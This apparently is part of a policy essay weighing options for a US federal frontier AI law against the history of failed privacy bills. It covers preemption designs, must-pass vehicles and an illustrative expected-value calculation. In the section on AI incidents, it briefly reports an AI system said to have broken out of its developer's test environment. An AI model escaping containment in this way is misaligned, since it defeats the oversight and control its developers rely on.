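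Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that AI model development is a national industry, because a developer spends heavily on one model and then serves each customer cheaply. One of their examples of an industry that needed uniform rules is aviation, which Congress put under a single agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules. A privacy rule is easier to confine to one state. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker & McKenzie, told Tech Brew that companies increasingly struggle to apply the strictest state privacy law nationwide, because the extra steps would drive users away. An AI developer has no such reason to publish a different safety framework for each state. California's frontier AI law may therefore protect people in Alabama almost as much as it protects Californians, while its privacy law protects them only a little. The national reach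 of AI development strengthens the case for a national rule, but it also means that people in other states lose less while Congress delays.

Frontier AI also threatens a different kind of harm. Privacy violations are common and often too small to prove in court, which is why consumer groups fought so hard for the right to sue. Lawsuits over a frontier model catastrophe might come too late, so a law has to work in advance, through testing, audits and reports. Negotiators can therefore mostly avoid the dispute over the right to sue, one of the two that held up the privacy bills. The drawback is that few voters have suffered this kind of harm, so an AI bill has no equivalent of the bereaved parents who lobby in person for the Kids Online Safety Act.

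National security strengthens the case for a federal law. Fu and Phillips-Robins use the examples of medicines and nuclear power to show that Congress tends to centralize regulation when safety depends on scarce expertise. They think the case for federal regulation is strongest for AI model development, but they warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck.

The security argument might win over some Republicans who dislike preemption. According to Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, preemption is the party's biggest internal divide on technology, because Republican states have passed rules that their governors want to keep. Those states have mostly not legislated on catastrophic risk, so a frontier law would override few of their rules. But a president can use national-security powers without Congress, as the June export controls on Anthropic's model showed, which may make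 a statute seem less necessary.

AI's faster technical change is a reason to write a law that officials can revise. The ADPPA would have limited companies to the data they needed, a test that would still make sense in 2026. A threshold of 10^26 training operations becomes outdated much faster, partly because developers now improve models by using more computing when the models answer questions, which the threshold does not count. A fixed ceiling on state law is therefore riskier for AI than it was for privacy. Restrepo notes that the FRONTIER Act would let officials adjust its thresholds by rule.

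AI incidents may create the lasting urgency that privacy lacked. In the sponsors' press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, and Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire". By September more members were willing to regulate AI development, though the path "may not be a quick one", according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). No federal law had followed by early December. Cambridge Analytica also made privacy urgent for a while, but Congress still passed nothing. AI incidents keep happening, however, so sponsors may get several chances.

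### A comprehensive AI statute

The best argument for a comprehensive statute is that it could offer something to each group that might otherwise oppose it. Child-safety groups, unions and consumer advocates got little from the Great American AI Act draft and risked losing state laws. A bill with strong rules on chatbots, hiring and layoffs might win their support. Like the EU's law, a comprehensive statute would also cover harms before they caused a scandal and make later rules easier to add.

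Constangy's *Back to the Future, Part II*, however, predicts that Congress will pass much narrower AI laws, because every omnibus privacy bill over five years "withered on the vine". The four-title AI draft's breadth did not win over many Democrats in June either. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

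A comprehensive statute would also force Congress to settle questions that nobody has much experience with. Butler thinks legislators should "start small, iterate and learn". Colorado and the EU both tried to settle such questions early and then weakened or postponed their broadest rules. Drafters could protect the frontier provisions by giving them their own enforcer and start date, as the EU did, but a bill divided this way loses some of the advantages of being comprehensive.

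### A narrow law with one-to-one preemption

A narrow frontier law would replace state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting with federal ones and leave the rest of state law alone. Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, defended it as an imperfect bill that "can actually pass this Congress". The states' experience gives some support for that reasoning. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

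Some companies may also accept narrow preemption. Jung quotes Anthropic as saying in 2026 that courts should read preemption narrowly and resolve ambiguity "in favor of preserving state authority". However, Anthropic later circulated a bill whose preemption wording it had to promise to rewrite.

The most serious objection concerns timing. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the act would displace state laws immediately, while the market for federally licensed auditors would take years to set up. If Congress passed the act in 2027 and the first licensed audits began in 2029, Illinois's audits, due to start in January 2028, would never happen, and the largest developers would face no required audits for a year or more.

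Drafters could fix this by letting each state rule survive until the matching federal duty takes effect. Carson's other complaints are harder to fix. The preemption has no end date, and courts might apply it to state laws on AI that harms patients or consumers. Carson also objects that developers themselves would still decide whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks, unless the government stepped in.

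### A federal floor

Lori Trahan has moved toward "floor preemption" in the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws that protect people less than the bill does and leave more protective ones in force. Her office called for this approach in a new summary of the bill published on November 19, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

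A federal floor would address the objection that led Speaker Pelosi to block the ADPPA, and a floor helped win Democratic votes for the children's online safety package. If Hakeem Jeffries becomes Speaker, he would not have to choose between a federal bill with a floor and New York's RAISE Act. States could also keep raising their standards, as New York did when it set a shorter reporting deadline than California's.

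A floor gives companies little. The tech trade group CCIA still wants a single rulebook, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. Democrats will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster, and President Trump has asked Congress to override state AI laws. Obernolte would have to accept much less preemption than the June draft offered.

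The wording also raises a practical problem, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. A state law might require reports within 24 hours but cover only incidents that cause deaths, while the federal bill allows 72 hours but covers more kinds of incident. Each would be stricter in one respect, and a court might take years to choose between them. A clause that let companies comply with both would avoid the question, but companies would lose the uniformity they want.

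Congress can later turn a federal floor into a ceiling that bars stricter state laws. It did so for car emissions in 1967, except in California, and did much the same for parts of credit reporting in 1996. A floor would at least let states keep their stricter laws until companies could win a majority in Congress for a second bill.

### Frontier rules in a must-pass bill

Sponsors could attach frontier rules to a must-pass bill whether the rules are written as a one-to-one law or a floor. This would help most with the FRONTIER Act's immediate problem, which is getting time on the House floor.

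The annual defense authorization is the natural choice, because it passes every year and already deals with national security. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have submitted an amendment on adversarial threats and AI security risks to the 2027 bill, according to the Congressional Record. An annual bill would also give Congress a regular chance to update the rules.

Opponents of regulation can use the same route. After losing the budget fight in 2025, Republicans looked again that November for a bill to which they could attach a block on state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). LawAI, a research institute, thought the defense bill was unlikely to include a moratorium. Butler reports that the bipartisan leaders drafting the bill did not support one, and that prominent Republican governors opposed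 it. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill saves floor time, but the bill's managers usually drop anything that might endanger the rest of it.

This favors small, uncontroversial provisions, such as a legal basis for the federal center that tests AI models. Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young already have a bill that would provide one. Jung thinks the bill could eventually displace state law by letting federal agencies take over the field. That seems unlikely while the center issues only voluntary guidance, which gives courts little reason to strike down a binding state rule. Auditor licensing and the power to stop a model would be much harder to attach quietly.

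### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how to weigh a stronger law against one more likely to pass. All the figures are illustrative.

Suppose existing state laws are worth 3 points of safety. A comprehensive federal act would be worth 10 points if it lasted, but it would have only a 0.1 chance of passing. A narrow act would be worth 7 points if it lasted and have a 0.3 chance of passing. If passed, either act would replace the state laws and have a 0.7 chance of lasting. If it did not last, for example because a later administration stopped enforcing it, it would be worth nothing and would still block state laws.

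| | Value if enacted | Chance of passing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal act | – | – | 3 |
| Comprehensive act | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.4 |
| Narrow act | 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 4.9 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.57 |

The narrow act comes out slightly ahead. The comprehensive act would do better if its chance of passing were above about 14 percent, since 3 + 0.14 × 4 is roughly 3.57. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to tell 10 percent from 14, so the example does not settle which act to pursue.

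This calculation is more useful for ruling laws out. A preemptive act is worse than no act if its strength multiplied by its chance of lasting is less than 3, however likely it is to pass. An act of strength 5 with an even chance of lasting would score 2.5. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Supreme Court lets Congress displace state law only as part of a federal scheme that regulates private conduct, but such a scheme can be weak.

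The value of the state laws matters just as much. If states would otherwise strengthen their laws until they were worth 5, the narrow act, worth 4.9, would no longer be an improvement. Bullock raises this concern when he warns that Congress might lock in a 2026 framework that later models outgrow. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption reduces the danger but does not remove it, because states could no longer improve their rules on the three subjects it covers.

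A federal floor would leave state laws in force if federal enforcement collapsed. A floor as strong and durable as the narrow act would be worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8, so it would need only about a 20 percent chance of passing to match the narrow act's expected value. Sponsors should therefore accept somewhat lower odds of passage, but not much lower, to keep state laws in place.

By the same arithmetic, attaching an act to a must-pass bill can lower the act's expected value. Suppose a place in the defense bill raised the narrow act's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.5, but the defense bill's managers first cut the act's strength from 7 to 5. The act's value if enacted would fall to 3.5 and its expected value to 3.25, so its sponsors would have done better to keep the stronger text and accept the lower chance of passing.

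### Whether a first law blocks a second

Some advocates fear that Congress will pass a modest law, consider the problem solved and not return to it. Subramanyam calls the FRONTIER Act "only the first step", but sponsors usually describe incremental bills that way.

Congress has strengthened some initial laws but not others. The Food and Drug Administration's powers grew over most of the twentieth century, partly in response to accidents. Reactor accidents in Idaho in 1961 and Michigan in 1966 added to the safety concerns that led Congress to create a separate nuclear regulator. Congress also strengthened medical privacy protections with a second law in 2009. But the 2003 spam law still lets senders of commercial email write to people until they opt out, and Congress has not extended the 1998 children's privacy law to teenagers.

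The first group had specialized agencies with broad responsibilities, and medicines and nuclear power also had visible accidents. The spam law gave enforcement to an agency with many other duties and removed most of the state laws that might have kept up pressure for further legislation. Children's privacy had an active regulator and still got no second statute, so an agency alone is not enough to produce one. These are the best-known cases, and forgotten first laws that led nowhere are probably more common.

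Recent bills suggest a subtler danger, that passing the popular part first leaves too little support for the rest. The broader crypto bill stalled after the stablecoin law passed, and a companion bill that would let victims sue stalled after the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed. Both stalled bills were more controversial from the start, so the order may not be why they stalled.

For frontier AI, the strongest version of this worry concerns preemption. A national standard is the main thing Congress can offer companies, and Congress can offer it only once. A narrow bill with a broad preemption clause would leave Congress with little to trade for a second law. One-to-one preemption would preserve some of Congress's bargaining power, because companies would still face state laws on children, privacy and automated decisions, and so would have a reason to negotiate.

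State laws are more encouraging. California settled for a light law in September 2025, and within ten months Illinois passed a similar one with independent audits. This shows that a modest law can serve as a model for a stricter one, but Illinois legislators had not already spent time and political capital on the subject.

Congress may get few opportunities to legislate. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advises advocates to prepare for the period right after the midterms and finish before the presidential primaries. If only one bill can pass in that period, passing the narrow act would in effect rule out a comprehensive one for several years. In the worked example, a narrow act that is certain to pass is worth 4.9, so refusing it would make sense only if that gave the comprehensive act a better than 47.5 percent chance of passing. No general privacy bill ever seemed to have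 odds that good, except perhaps the ADPPA in the weeks after its committee vote.

### What waiting leaves in place

Holding out for a broad law, however, risks leaving people with no protection, and in privacy it left many with very little. More than half the states still have no general privacy law. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Tech Brew that the main problem with legislating state by state is how many people get no protection.

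Holding out did not produce a better federal bill either. The SECURE Data Act of 2026 would protect people less than the ADPPA that critics rejected four years earlier.

Critics of federal AI preemption have so far gained by waiting. Each version of Obernolte and Trahan's proposal, from the June draft to Trahan's November summary, would displace fewer state laws than the one before. But the elections probably made the last change much more likely, so that change is not a reason to expect further delay to keep improving the terms.

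Waiting would also not leave frontier AI unregulated, since three states have laws that reach the main developers and the EU requires them to report serious incidents. But the protection is weaker than this suggests. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to European regulators, and contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to such incidents.

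Bullock expects that without a statute, the executive branch and the intelligence agencies will handle the most serious risks case by case, with little transparency and doubtful legal authority. Nothing really comparable happened with privacy. When Congress failed to pass the ADPPA, companies mostly carried on as before, and states filled some of the gap. If Congress fails to pass a frontier AI law, the commerce secretary can still order a model off the market, but no federal statute will require anyone to check whether the next model is safe.
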